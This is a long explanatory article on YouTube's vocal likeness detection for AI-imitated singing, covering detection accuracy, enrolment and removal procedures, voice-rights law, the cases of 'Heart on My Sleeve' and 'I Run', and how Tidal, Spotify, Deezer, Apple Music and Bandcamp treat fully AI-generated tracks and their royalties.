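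Long careers can also make singers harder to identify. In the same test with 1,500 singers, the Deezer system identified 68.1% of singers who had five to nine songs in the training data, but only 51.5% of those with 20 or more. The researchers suggest that changes in style, production or the voice itself may explain the difference. A service could keep several references for such an artist, perhaps one from each period, but unrelated singers would then have more chances to match one of them.

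If a singer licenses a model of their voice to a producer, the resulting song is synthetic and resembles the singer, so a perfect detector would report it. The audio doesn't show that the producer had permission, so YouTube would need a record of the agreement, or the singer would have to recognise the song and leave it up. For its face tool, YouTube lets uploaders dispute a block by showing explicit consent, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026).

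**A blend of two singers.** Suppose a generator mixed the voice of the singer in the earlier example with that of a second singer, whose embedding is the same as upload C's, (−1, 2, 2). If the blend fell exactly halfway between the two, at (0.5, 1.5, 2), its similarity to each singer would be 0.85, so a threshold of 0.8 would match both and a threshold of 0.9 would match neither. If the two voices had a similarity of 0, the blend would score only 0.71 with each. A mixture of very different voices could therefore fall below a threshold that an imitation of either voice alone would meet. Real generators may not produce an exact average, and listeners might hear one singer much more than the other.

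A duet is easier to analyse because the singers usually take turns, so software can compare each segment separately instead of averaging the whole song. Galka reports that Pex did this with an AI song that imitated Drake, Travis Scott and 21 Savage at different points.

**An artist's style in another voice.** A generated song might copy Drake's subject matter, rhythms and production in a voice that sounds nothing like his. A tool limited to voices should not flag it, even if the title names Drake. Software that had learned to recognise his usual backing might flag it anyway, which is another reason to isolate the vocal. Vocal habits such as vibrato and breathiness are harder to separate from the voice because they are partly matters of style. The 2025 voice conversion challenge tested singing style and singer identity separately, and found that AI recordings differed from real ones more in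 style than in identity. A detector that used these habits might catch a copied voice more easily, but it might also match another singer who had learned to sing the same way.

### How YouTube developed the tool

YouTube announced its work on detecting imitated singing more than two years before the December 2026 release. Its September 2024 post, *New tools to protect creators and artists*, said the company had developed "synthetic-singing identification technology within Content ID" and planned to test it with partners in early 2025. The post also described a separate tool, still in development, for finding AI-generated faces. SiliconANGLE's *YouTube works to address AI-generated content management for creators with new tools* (2024) dates the announcement to 5 September.

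YouTube released the face tool to the public first. Rijo writes that YouTube announced a partnership with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, in December 2024 and named its first creator testers in April 2025. Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) reported in September that YouTube planned a wider release, which began on 21 October for members of the Partner Program.

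To join YouTube's face-detection tool, a creator provides an identity document and a short selfie video, from which YouTube makes a mathematical description of the face. YouTube then checks each new upload once against the enrolled faces, but doesn't search older videos. If the singing tool worked the same way, an artist who joined in December 2026 wouldn't find imitations uploaded in September. Diab writes only that the singing tool "automatically scans YouTube", so it's unclear whether it searches older videos.

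In March 2026 YouTube extended the face tool to a trial group of politicians, officials and journalists. The tool still searched only for faces, though a YouTube executive, Amjad Hanif, said the company was looking into voice impersonation (Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026)). Hanif said creators had asked YouTube to remove relatively few of the videos the tool found, because most were "fairly benign" or good for their business. Singers may react differently, since an imitation can compete with their own songs.

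The next month, YouTube opened the face tool to celebrities and their agents, even if the celebrity had no YouTube channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). The new singing tool is also open to representatives, which suits singers whose label or manager runs their accounts.

YouTube was also preparing to add speaking voices to the face tool. In September, Macdonald's (2026) *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* described this as an additional layer to make matches more accurate. Stout's *Made on YouTube 2026* reported that it was due later in the year. A speaking voice can support a match already made from a face, but an AI song may not show a face. Singing also covers a wider range of sounds than speech, so a sample of an artist talking might be a poor reference for their singing.

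The singing-voice technology stayed in trial much longer than the face tool. A YouTube page archived in July 2026 still described it as being tested with partners. Diab doesn't say whether the December tool uses the system announced in 2024, although both have the same purpose. He also gives no trial results, such as how many imitations the technology found or how often artists rejected a match.

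### The "industry-first" claim

Diab calls vocal likeness detection "industry-first technology". YouTube had already described its face tool the same way. Other companies had worked on recognising imitated singers well before December 2026, so the claim is too broad if it refers to the basic technology.

In June 2023, Deezer announced a tool to detect and tag AI vocal clones, two months after "Heart on My Sleeve", an AI song imitating Drake and The Weeknd, became a hit. Inquirer Entertainment's *Deezer to detect AI-generated music clones* (2023) reported that the system was also meant to alert artists and labels. Deezer described parts of the system as an aim, so it is uncertain how much of it was working then. A year later, Deezer's researchers still reported large drops in accuracy on cloned voices.

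Pex has a stronger claim to have preceded YouTube. By March 2024 it had matched the voices in "Heart on My Sleeve" to genuine recordings by Drake and The Weeknd, and said it could recognise a voice from as little as ten seconds. Handy (2024) reports in *Keeping it real* that Pex also recognised Liam Gallagher's voice that October in a new AI song imitating Oasis. Pex chose these demonstrations and they come without error rates, but they show software doing the central part of the job more than two years before YouTube's release.

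YouTube could defend a narrower claim. Pex sells identification to rights holders, while YouTube runs the site it searches and can act on what it finds. Neither Pex's articles nor Deezer's 2023 announcement describes a tool that lets a singer opt in, see AI imitations across a video service, and ask that service to remove them.

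## What an artist can do about an imitation

Vocal likeness detection helps singers find imitations, but it doesn't let them delete any themselves. Diab confirms that the artist or a representative opts in, YouTube reports matches, and the artist then requests removal of each match or leaves it up. He doesn't explain how to enrol, what an artist must supply, or how YouTube judges a request. YouTube has published those details for its face tool, and the voice tool may work similarly.

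### Opting in

To join the face tool, a channel's owner or manager opens "Content detection" and then "Likeness" in YouTube Studio, and agrees to a biometric search. The next step is to submit an identity document and a selfie video. Verification can take up to five days, according to YouTube's instructions from April 2026. Each person who appears on camera has to enrol separately.

The identity check prevents someone from enrolling under another person's name. Singers need the same protection, because an impostor could otherwise ask YouTube to remove their genuine songs. But a selfie doesn't show how someone's singing sounds, so the voice tool must use some other reference. Diab doesn't say whether artists submit a recording or YouTube uses their existing releases.

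A clear recording of a voice is useful for cloning it, so an artist may also want to know how YouTube handles that reference. For the face tool, YouTube keeps enrolment data for up to three years after the person last signs in, and deletes it if they opt out. It promises not to train Google's generative models on the data without consent. Participants can separately choose whether YouTube may use their "face and voice templates" to improve its detection. YouTube hasn't confirmed that the same terms apply to singing.

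### Reviewing a match

The face tool puts possible matches in a review list, which the participant can filter by a video's views or a channel's subscribers. An artist with hundreds of matches could start with the ones that reach the most people. The channel's editors can also review matches and file complaints.

For each match, the participant can request removal on privacy or copyright grounds, or archive the match, which leaves the video online. They can later reopen an archived match or retract a removal request. Diab doesn't say which of these extra options the voice tool has. GeekRadar argues that a singer needs enough evidence to judge a match, but YouTube hasn't shown what its reports contain. For a three-hour mix, it would help to know when the imitated voice enters.

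A copyright request would suit an imitation that reuses a real backing track, but it gives the artist less privacy than a privacy complaint, in which YouTube withholds the claimant's name and contact details. YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request* warns that the law requires YouTube to share some of the claimant's information with the uploader.

Before December, artists could already ask YouTube to remove AI copies of their voices. Amjad Hanif, the YouTube executive responsible for creator products, told Axios in 2025 that detection would "scale that protection". Without the detection tool, an artist has to find each imitation and report it using YouTube's form *Submit a Privacy Complaint against AI-generated or other synthetic or altered content*. The artist gives their legal name, a link, the relevant times in the video, an explanation of how AI imitated them, and a signature. They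 must also describe their "appearance or actions" in the content, which is awkward when a video contains only a voice and a still picture. One form covers up to five items.

### How YouTube judges a request

YouTube's *AI*, an overview of its policies, explains that participants in likeness detection can request removal of a video that violates the privacy guidelines. YouTube will probably apply those guidelines to singing voices too, though Diab doesn't mention them. Axios reported in March 2026 that, with the face tool, a request doesn't guarantee that the video will be removed.

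YouTube lists six factors for AI-generated likenesses in its guidelines. The fake Eminem song "I'm Back", which Tangermann described in September, shows how they might apply:

| Factor | "I'm Back" |
|---|---|
| Is the content altered or synthetic? | Yes. |
| Did the uploader disclose this to viewers? | Not clearly. The title gave no hint and there was no AI label, but the description called the project "fan-made". |
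| Can others uniquely identify the person? | Yes. The uploader named Eminem, and commenters praised him for the song. |
| Is it realistic? | Arguably. It fooled many listeners, though Tangermann found the vocals "plasticky". |
| Is it parody, satire or otherwise of public interest? | Tangermann reports no sign of this. |
| Does it show a well-known person in sensitive behaviour, such as crime or a product endorsement? | Tangermann mentions none. |

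On these facts Eminem would have a strong case, but YouTube doesn't publish how it weighs each factor. A clear AI label in the title would have helped the uploader. So would lyrics that mocked Eminem, because YouTube allows parody. A "fan-made" disclaimer alone doesn't make a song a parody.

Fame can both help and hinder an artist who wants an imitation removed. YouTube requires that other people can recognise the person, a condition Eminem meets far more easily than a singer with 300 listeners. But the company also warns that there may be a "higher bar" for removing content about well-known people. That makes sense for satire of politicians, but it is less obvious why a famous singer should find it harder to remove a counterfeit song.

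YouTube announced a separate rule for music in November 2023. *Our approach to responsible AI innovation* said that YouTube's music partners could request removal of AI music that "mimics an artist's unique singing or rapping voice". YouTube would consider whether the upload was the subject of news reporting, analysis or critique of the synthetic vocals. A documentary that played a fake Drake verse to explain voice cloning would therefore have a better chance of staying up than an upload of the full song.

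At first, only labels and distributors representing artists in YouTube's early AI music experiments could use this rule. One experiment was Dream Track, which generated short songs in the voices of artists who had agreed to take part, including T-Pain (Smithsonian Magazine). YouTube promised to extend access to more companies, but in the meantime a singer's protection depended partly on whether their label represented artists in these experiments.

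The two sets of rules also differ over who can make a request. YouTube designed the 2023 rule for companies, but under its privacy guidelines the complaint must come from the person or, in most other cases, a legal representative. YouTube refuses privacy complaints made on behalf of a company. A label could perhaps complain as a singer's legal representative, but not on the grounds that an imitation had hurt its own sales. Diab announced the voice tool for "artists and their representatives" but didn't explain what authority a representative needs.

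### What the uploader can do

After a privacy complaint, YouTube may give the uploader time to remove or edit the video. The guidelines set no fixed deadline. The uploader can cut out the imitation with YouTube's Trim tool, or delete the video, in which case YouTube closes the complaint. Making the video private doesn't count, because the uploader could make it public again. If the imitation stays online, YouTube reviews the complaint and makes the final decision. Someone who uploads another version after a removal risks having their account suspended.

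By August 2026, some claims under the face tool could block a video directly. Rijo (2026) reported in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that an uploader could dispute a block on four grounds, and that a block didn't count as a strike, a formal penalty against a channel. A week later, AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026* still described a process in which the participant files a request and YouTube's reviewers decide. YouTube may have been running both processes at once.

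Diab writes that artists can "request removal" of a song, so they probably can't block it themselves. The difference would matter for a song that goes viral, because it would keep collecting plays while YouTube considered the request. A block would take the song down while the uploader disputed it, which would be worse for a tribute singer whose real voice YouTube had mistaken for AI.

Under US law, an uploader can contest a copyright removal by sending a counter-notice stating that it was a mistake. YouTube then normally restores the video after 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant goes to court. YouTube's privacy guidelines have no equivalent formal process.

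### Removing, tolerating or licensing an imitation

Removal makes most sense when listeners mistake the imitation for a real release. "I'm Back" appeared above some of Eminem's own singles when people searched for his name, so it competed with him for plays and attributed words to him that he never rapped. But removing the song from YouTube doesn't affect copies on other sites, which the tool doesn't cover, according to AIR Media-Tech.

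An artist might leave up a fan's affectionate cover that has a few hundred views, since the lost income could matter less than the goodwill they would lose by removing it. They can wait and see whether the audience grows, but in the meantime the uploader may keep earning advertising money while the artist gets nothing.

An artist can share that money by licensing their voice, but they have to arrange the license outside the tool. In April 2023 the singer Grimes offered to split the royalties equally with anyone who made a successful AI song using her voice. A more cautious artist could approve each song first and limit the lyrics or how long the producer may use the voice. A singer with a record contract may also need the label's permission.

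YouTube could make licensing easier by letting artists earn from matches, as rights holders do with Content ID. In an earlier statement on AI music, YouTube said it wanted to develop "new monetization and attribution frameworks" with the music industry. The voice tool doesn't let artists earn from matches yet because, as Diab told Flynn, control has to come first.

The best argument for payment is that neither of the two choices artists now have gives them income from the imitation. According to YouTube's copyright reports, rights holders choose to earn money from over 90% of their Content ID claims, so many artists might accept an imitation if they were paid for it. Payment would also give artists with little time a reason to review their matches.

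One objection is that a voice match doesn't show who should get the money. An original song may have a human lyricist and a producer who played the instruments, and a blended voice may resemble two singers. YouTube would have to decide how much of the income to attribute to the voice. A fully AI-generated track earns no subscription payout, so any payment would have to come from advertising.

False matches would also become more costly. At a threshold of 0.7, the hypothetical detector from the previous section produced 850 correct matches and 300 false ones. If each upload had earned $100 and YouTube gave the matched artist half, the artist would receive $57,500, including $15,000 from people who hadn't imitated them. Reviewing the matches should catch many of these mistakes, but the artist would lose money by reporting them, so YouTube would need an independent way for uploaders to appeal.

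### Voice rights in law

Copyright protects a recording of a singer, but not the voice itself. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of a protected one. A new song that imitates a singer's voice may therefore infringe no copyright. Whether a developer broke copyright law by training a generator on the singer's recordings is a separate question.

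American singers rely instead on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. This right comes from state law and varies by state. The best-known case on voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). After Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford car commercial, the company's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The agency had permission to use the song, and the federal appeals court agreed that "a voice is not copyrightable". But it ruled that deliberately imitating a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product was unlawful in California.

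*Midler* doesn't fully settle whether singers can sue over AI songs that imitate their voices. The case concerned an advertisement, but an AI song is a creative work, and the constitutional protection of free speech is usually stronger for creative works. The ruling also gives little protection to singers who aren't widely known.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their voice, and defines "voice" to include a simulation that people can readily identify as that person. A singer can sue someone who knowingly makes an unauthorised imitation available to the public, or who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce such imitations. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the artist's behalf. The Act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, such as news, criticism and parody.

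Suing YouTube can be harder than suing the uploader. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. It has an exception for intellectual property, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers state publicity rights. The appeals court for California and neighbouring states has limited the exception to federal law, while the appeals court in Philadelphia allowed a newsreader's publicity claim against Facebook to go ahead in 2021.

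The NO FAKES Act would avoid much of this uncertainty by creating a federal right. The version that senators introduced in 2025 would let people control realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance, and would require websites to remove unauthorised replicas after a valid notice. YouTube endorsed that version, which had exceptions for news, commentary and parody. According to AIR Media-Tech, which provides services to YouTube creators, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a 2026 version, S. 4591, on 18 June, but by late August neither the full Senate nor the House of Representatives had passed it.

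Denmark has instead proposed putting the protection in its copyright law. Under the government's draft of July 2025, people could object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their voice or appearance without consent. Performers would get additional protection against imitations of their performances. Parody and satire would be exempt. The government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, though parliament could change the draft's terms.

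Some European courts protect voices under existing law. PPC Land reports that a Berlin court ruled in August 2025 that an AI clone of a voice had breached personality rights, and awarded €4,000. Most lawsuits cost much more than that, so a free removal request may be more useful to many singers. YouTube applies its privacy guidelines worldwide, including in countries where the imitation is legal.

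### Two imitations that became hits

"Heart on My Sleeve", a song imitating Drake and The Weeknd, was released in April 2023 under the name Ghostwriter. Gizmodo reported that it had more than 600,000 plays. Universal Music, the artists' record company, used copyright claims to get YouTube and other services to take it down, although copyright doesn't protect a voice. According to The Verge, the YouTube claim was about a short sample of a producer's spoken tag at the start of the song. Without that sample, Universal would have had a much weaker copyright claim.

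With the voice tool, Universal wouldn't have needed the sample. If Drake or The Weeknd had opted in, YouTube could have reported the song and the copies that other people uploaded. Pex's software later recognised both voices, so detection was technically possible. It is less certain that a removal request would have succeeded, because Ghostwriter openly promoted the song as AI, and YouTube's guidelines count disclosure in the uploader's favour. The 2023 rule would have been a better basis for the request because it specifically covers imitated singing, but YouTube only announced it seven months after the song came out.

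"I Run", by the British dance act HAVEN., is a harder case. The song spread on TikTok in October 2025, and many listeners thought the singer was Jorja Smith. Streaming services removed it after music companies complained that it impersonated an artist. Harrison Walker, one of its producers, said he had sung the vocal himself and used Suno to transform his voice. The act then released a new version with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon. Smith's label, FAMM, objected to both versions and sought a share of the royalties.

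If Smith had opted in, the tool might have flagged the original upload on YouTube. But the resemblance might have fallen below YouTube's threshold even though it convinced listeners. Smith could have cited their confusion as evidence that people could identify her. Walker, who denied copying her, could have replied that he used his own voice and that no singer owns a style. YouTube would have had to decide between them, and its guidelines don't specify how close a resemblance must be.

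The tool would have done nothing about the re-recorded version, because Aragon's voice is real. It also could not have given FAMM a share of the royalties. Since the song first became popular on TikTok, a removal from YouTube would have come after much of the audience had heard it.

### Who may be left out

Artists who haven't opted in still have to find imitations themselves and use the complaint form. Some of these artists have never heard of the tool, and others don't want to give YouTube biometric data. The face tool is closed to people under 18 and unavailable in some countries, and YouTube hasn't said whether the voice tool has the same limits.

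Unsigned singers may have trouble getting access to the voice tool. When YouTube was testing the face tool, the distributor EmuBands could offer it only to its artists with an Official Artist Channel, a verified channel that collects an artist's music in one place (EmuBands' *YouTube Likeness Detection Tool (Beta)*). YouTube later opened that tool to adults with ordinary channels. If it follows the same order with the voice tool, independent singers may wait months longer than stars. Even with access, a singer with only two or three recordings may have too little material for a reliable reference, and might fail the test of being recognisable to others.

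A dead singer can't record a selfie or pass a live identity check, so YouTube would need another way to enrol estates, using old recordings and proof of the estate's authority. For now, YouTube's *Protecting your identity* allows a dead person's closest relatives or legal representatives to request removal once YouTube has verified the death. They may have to find the imitations themselves, even though Tennessee law protects a voice for at least ten years after death and the Danish draft would protect it for fifty.

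## Choosing between labels, lower ranking, no pay and removal

Once a service has found an AI track, it can label it, recommend it less often, stop paying for it or remove it. YouTube uses the first three, with different tests for each. Tidal tried labels and no pay for about five months, then announced that it would delete every fully AI-generated track it finds.

### What each measure changes

Suppose a fully AI-generated song gets 1,000 subscriber plays a month, 700 from recommendations and 300 from people who search for the song or have saved it. Each play earns 0.2 cents, and an AI label would put off one listener in ten. These figures are invented.

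| Measure | Plays a month | Uploader's payout |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | $2.00 |
| Label | 900 | $1.80 |
| No recommendations | 300 | $0.60 |
| No pay | 1,000 | $0 |
| Removal | 0 | $0 |

If the service withholds pay, the uploader loses the whole payout but the song keeps all its listeners. Ending recommendations leaves the uploader some money but takes 700 plays away from the song. Some of those plays would go to human musicians, who might also gain a follower or sell a concert ticket. A service that wants to protect musicians' audiences as well as their income therefore needs more than a payout rule.

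Labels have the least effect on either. They inform listeners who look at them, but Bonggolto (2026) points out in *YouTube Music adds AI labels as synthetic songs flood streaming* that YouTube Music's labels don't remove AI songs from anyone's feed.

The measures also differ in the harm they do when a service wrongly flags a human recording. A wrong label may embarrass the musician, but the musician can see it. A service can repay money it withheld by mistake. If it lowered the song's ranking, it can't bring back the listeners who would have found the song through recommendations. Lower ranking is also hard to notice, since a song can lose plays for many reasons. Removal deprives the musician of audience and income, and breaks every link to the song.

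### Rules at other services

In June 2026 Tidal still accepted fully AI-generated music, saying that artists should be free to experiment with AI tools, according to ChannelNews' *Tidal Cracks Down On AI Music With New Labels And Royalty Ban*. It labelled the tracks and stopped paying royalties on them. Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties* dates the end of payments to 29 June, but 404 Media's *Tidal says it won't pay royalties for AI-generated music* (2026) includes a comment from Tidal that gives 15 July.

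Tidal's ban begins on 9 December 2026. Giella reports that it also bars distributors from delivering fully AI-generated tracks, but that music people made with help from AI can stay. Boles writes that Tidal expects to finish the removals by the start of 2027. He and Bonifacic (2026), in *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely*, put the number of tracks at 29 million, while Resnikoff gives roughly 27 million. Tidal said musicians shouldn't find their work "buried under tracks no one asked for". It had already taken down over 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using another artist's name.

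Spotify has no general rule against fully AI-generated tracks. Its "AI Persona" badge, which it began showing in September, marks artist profiles that don't represent a real person. Spotify doesn't recommend music from these profiles by default, and the people behind them can appeal against the badge. Because the badge concerns the artist's public identity, someone who releases generated songs under their own name and photograph doesn't need one, but a guitarist who plays every note might get one for using a photorealistic generated face.

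On 20 October Spotify said it had removed more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026). The 75 million removals in that headline probably didn't all happen in 2026, because Spotify had announced the same figure earlier. AI tracks still earn standard royalties on legitimate streams, according to Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026).

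Since 2024, a track on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. Flynn reports that Spotify has said this threshold helps keep money from AI tracks. It prevents tiny payments to huge numbers of tracks, but it also excludes human musicians with very small audiences. It wouldn't have stopped Michael Smith, whose bots produced 80.9 million streams in one month. A year at that rate on Spotify could have put about 970,000 tracks over the threshold, more than the hundreds of thousands he is said to have made.

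Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks, keeps them out of recommendations and lets listeners hide them. It withholds payment for fraudulent streams, whether the music was made by people or AI.

Apple Music relies on record labels and distributors to tag AI content, according to TechRadar's *Tidal just drew a line in the sand on AI music*. Reports differ on whether listeners can see these tags. Creative Bloq wrote in August that Apple had introduced a "Made With AI" label, but in December Boles said Apple was still planning the label, citing an email that Billboard had reported.

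Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has the broadest ban. In January 2026 it prohibited music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, as Hot Press' *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* (2026) reports. Its staff may remove tracks they suspect are AI-generated, and users can report them, according to Engadget's *Bandcamp prohibits music made ‘wholly or in substantial part’ by AI*. A singer with an entirely generated backing could break Bandcamp's rule and still receive a subscription payout from YouTube. Bandcamp said it was putting human creativity first. Dilution can't be its reason, because it doesn't pay artists from a shared pool.

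| Service | Date | Treatment of fully AI-generated tracks | Royalties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 4 December 2026 | Keeps them online and recommends low-quality ones less | Advertising only | Diab, Flynn |
| Tidal | 9 December 2026 | Removes them and rejects new deliveries | None | Giella |
| Spotify | 20 October 2026 | Keeps spam and AI Personas out of recommendations | Yes, from 1,000 streams a year | Stereogum, Flynn |
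| Deezer | 13 October 2026 (filter) | Labels them, doesn't recommend them, lets listeners hide them | Yes, except on fraudulent streams | Flynn |
| Apple Music | August 2026 (reported) | Has labels and distributors tag them | No AI exclusion reported | Creative Bloq |
| Bandcamp | January 2026 | Bans them, along with substantially AI-generated music | None | Engadget |

### Recommending low-quality AI music less often

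Diab writes that at the start of 2026 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, made low-quality AI content one of the company's main concerns for the year. YouTube's third measure follows from that priority. According to Houghton, Diab presented the change to music recommendations to Billboard mainly as a way to reduce spam.

Whether a recording is "fully AI" depends on how someone made it, so the answer is the same for every listener and doesn't change after release, even if YouTube has trouble finding it out. "Low quality" is a judgement about the result, and people can reasonably disagree. One subscriber may play a generated song every day while another skips it after five seconds.

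YouTube combines the two ideas by promising to recommend less of the music that is both low-quality and AI-generated. This wording doesn't cover dull human recordings or good AI-generated ones. It also isn't limited to *fully* generated music, so a partly AI-generated track could keep its payout but be recommended less.

YouTube has not explained how it measures quality in music. Its rules on advertising income give some indication. In July it listed three kinds of content that can't earn money: generic and repetitive material, "off-putting" or emotionally manipulative material, and AI personas. Creative Bloq criticised YouTube for enforcing such rules only after it had recommended the videos, sometimes to millions of people. Reducing recommendations could prevent some of that exposure if YouTube acts before a track becomes popular.

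Spotify has published more about its method, which combines listeners' behaviour and feedback, upload patterns, the data delivered with a track, and several outside AI detectors. Spotify also looks for duplicates, mass uploads and artificially short tracks. Houghton mentions skip rates as one of the signals.

Each of these signals can mislead. Listeners may skip a ten-minute experimental piece far more often than an ordinary pop song, although the few who stay may love it. Hardly anyone skips a generated sleep track, because most listeners play it to fall asleep. View counts are also unreliable. Since 24 August, YouTube has counted a view of a long video as soon as playback starts, so a misleading title can raise the count even if nobody enjoys the music.

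Combining signals should reduce these errors. An account that delivers 500 similar tracks in a day, most of which listeners abandon, is probably producing spam whether or not a detector recognises the generator. Lower ranking is therefore useful against tracks the payout rule misses. But an uploader whose song gets few recommendations has no clear decision to appeal, and YouTube could change its measure of quality without anyone outside noticing.

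### The argument for withholding pay

Diab hasn't set out a full argument for the payout rule, but his statements suggest one with four premises:

1. Subscribers pay to support people who make music.
2. Fully AI-generated tracks take some of that money, although no such person made them.
3. YouTube can identify these tracks reliably enough.
4. Withholding their payouts harms fewer people than banning them would.

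If all four are true, YouTube has good reason to stop the payouts and leave the tracks online.

Many people subscribe to avoid advertisements, and some choose to hear AI songs. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper, reports that an AI band, The Velvet Sundown, reached more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025. Some of those listeners may have thought the band was human. But even when a subscriber knowingly plays only generated songs, YouTube now divides the music part of their fee entirely among other people's recordings.

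One reply is that such subscribers are unusual. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) cites a study by the data company Luminate, which found that interest in AI music was falling, particularly among the youngest listeners. In June, Tidal's editor-in-chief said that many subscribers didn't want to hear wholly AI-generated music (The Next Web, 2026). But the popularity of AI music doesn't determine what is fair to subscribers who like it.

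A better reply is that pro rata division never sent a subscriber's fee only to the music they played. Subscription money already goes to musicians most subscribers have never heard, and Diab writes about who *should* benefit from it. The premise is more convincing as a statement of how YouTube wants to use the pool than as a claim about why people subscribe.

**Whether a person made the track**

Someone who writes lyrics, compares dozens of generated versions and rejects most of them has put thought and time into a song. Telisha Jones, who writes Xania Monet's lyrics, would have good reason to object to the claim that nobody made her music.

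Defenders of the rule can answer that the pool for recordings pays for recorded performances, and that a prompt isn't a performance. Jones would then have a claim only as a songwriter, so this defense works only if YouTube still pays songwriters when it excludes a recording.

Speed is also a practical reason to treat prompting differently. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* describes generation as almost instantaneous, whereas a human song can take days or weeks. If both earn the same per play, someone with a generator can release many more tracks for the same effort, and human musicians can't keep up by working harder. This argument applies much less to someone who spends a month on one generated song than to bulk uploaders.

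Published AI music detectors make more mistakes on unfamiliar human music than their headline scores suggest, and YouTube has released no error rate. Stereogum quotes Spotify's warning that AI detection "has limitations" and will become harder as generators improve. Boles calls withholding pay the cheapest measure YouTube could have chosen and the hardest to audit. Unpaid tracks stay on the site, so outsiders can't count them.

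How accurate a detector needs to be depends on how much harm its mistakes do. A detector that is too inaccurate to justify deleting songs might still be good enough for withholding money, provided YouTube repaid musicians who won an appeal. Tidal has taken a similar view of "substantially" AI-generated music, which is harder to detect. Mixdown's *Tidal will stop paying royalties on 100% AI-generated music from July 15* (2026) reports that Tidal planned to extend its label to this music later, and Tidal made extending its policies conditional on better detection.

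Although YouTube limits its rule to fully AI-generated tracks, it still has to distinguish them from songs with a real singer over a generated backing. This is the weakest of the four premises, and the one YouTube could do most to support, by publishing an error rate, the number of tracks it reclassifies and the results of appeals.

Critics who want removal can point to Tidal, which stopped paying for fully AI-generated tracks in the summer. Those tracks still made up 43% of deliveries in the 90 days before Tidal announced its ban. Unpaid tracks also still appear in search results and compete for listeners, and on YouTube they can still earn advertising money.

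Tidal's experience is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who upload to many services at once lose little by including a small one that doesn't pay. Losing YouTube's payouts could matter more to them. A ban would also take songs away from listeners who want them and from people like Jones, and a wrongly flagged musician would lose their whole YouTube audience.

DistroKid, the distributor that Universal is suing, has shown how removal can go wrong. In October it pulled tracks from streaming services. Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, reported complaints from independent artists that it had removed music they had the right to release. Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, asked how many of the removed uploads weren't AI. Neither report establishes how many complaints were justified.

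Besides withholding pay alone or banning AI songs, YouTube could withhold pay and let listeners filter the songs out. Deezer already lets each subscriber choose whether to do this. A YouTube filter would depend on the same uncertain classifications, so it would hide wrongly flagged human songs from listeners who switched it on. But those listeners would have chosen that risk, and everyone else could still hear the songs. YouTube has not explained why it doesn't offer a filter.

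### Record companies as critics and licensors of AI

Constantin reports that music executives lobbied YouTube and Spotify for months to stop paying subscription money for fully AI-generated songs. Houghton says all three major record groups took part. In a statement quoted by Stereogum, Universal's Michael Nash called YouTube's decision an example of what artists should expect "from every platform", which puts pressure on Spotify in particular.

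The same companies earn money from AI. Universal has licensed recordings and songs to Spotify for a tool that will let fans make AI covers and remixes. Spotify will sell the tool as an extra for Premium subscribers, and participating artists and songwriters will receive a share. Kobalt, a large independent music publisher, has signed a similar agreement.

Universal's two positions are consistent, because it objects to AI music that takes artists' money and supports AI music that pays them with their consent. But the two policies also suit its business. If licensed tools earn money from subscriptions and unlicensed generators don't, more of the income from AI music will pass through companies that own large catalogues. An independent musician not covered by the licensing agreements gains only from the exclusion of unlicensed generators.

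The American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner Music over an AI deal, arguing that the label hadn't offered artists "compensation or credit" for the use of their music to train AI models. In July 2026, Warner asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*. The union's complaint shows that a label can consent to a use of music that the musicians haven't agreed to.

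### Google's Lyria and the training lawsuit

Google too pays human musicians, through YouTube, and offers a tool, Lyria, that lets people generate songs that compete with theirs. Boles, citing Music Business Worldwide, reports that independent artists have sued Google, claiming that it used music from YouTube to train Lyria 3.

The artists' complaint is about the music used to train Lyria, whereas the payout rule covers the songs it generates. If Google did train Lyria on their uploads without permission, excluding Lyria's songs from the pool would reduce some of the later competition but wouldn't pay anyone for the training. Google could point to YouTube's terms of service, which give the company a broad licence to use uploaded videos. The artists could reply that letting YouTube host a song doesn't mean agreeing to help build a replacement for it. Their claim remains an allegation, and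 Boles reports no ruling.

The payout rule applies to songs made with Google's Lyria as well as those made with Suno, which counts against the simplest suspicion about Google's motives, that it wants to favor its own tool. But Google can still earn money from people who use Lyria, from advertisements beside their songs, and from subscribers who listen to them.

### Universal v. DistroKid

Universal sued DistroKid in Delaware federal court on 15 September 2026, calling it an "AI-slop pipeline" (Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*). DistroKid says it delivers about 40% of all new music worldwide, so a ruling on what it must check could affect much of the music that reaches YouTube.

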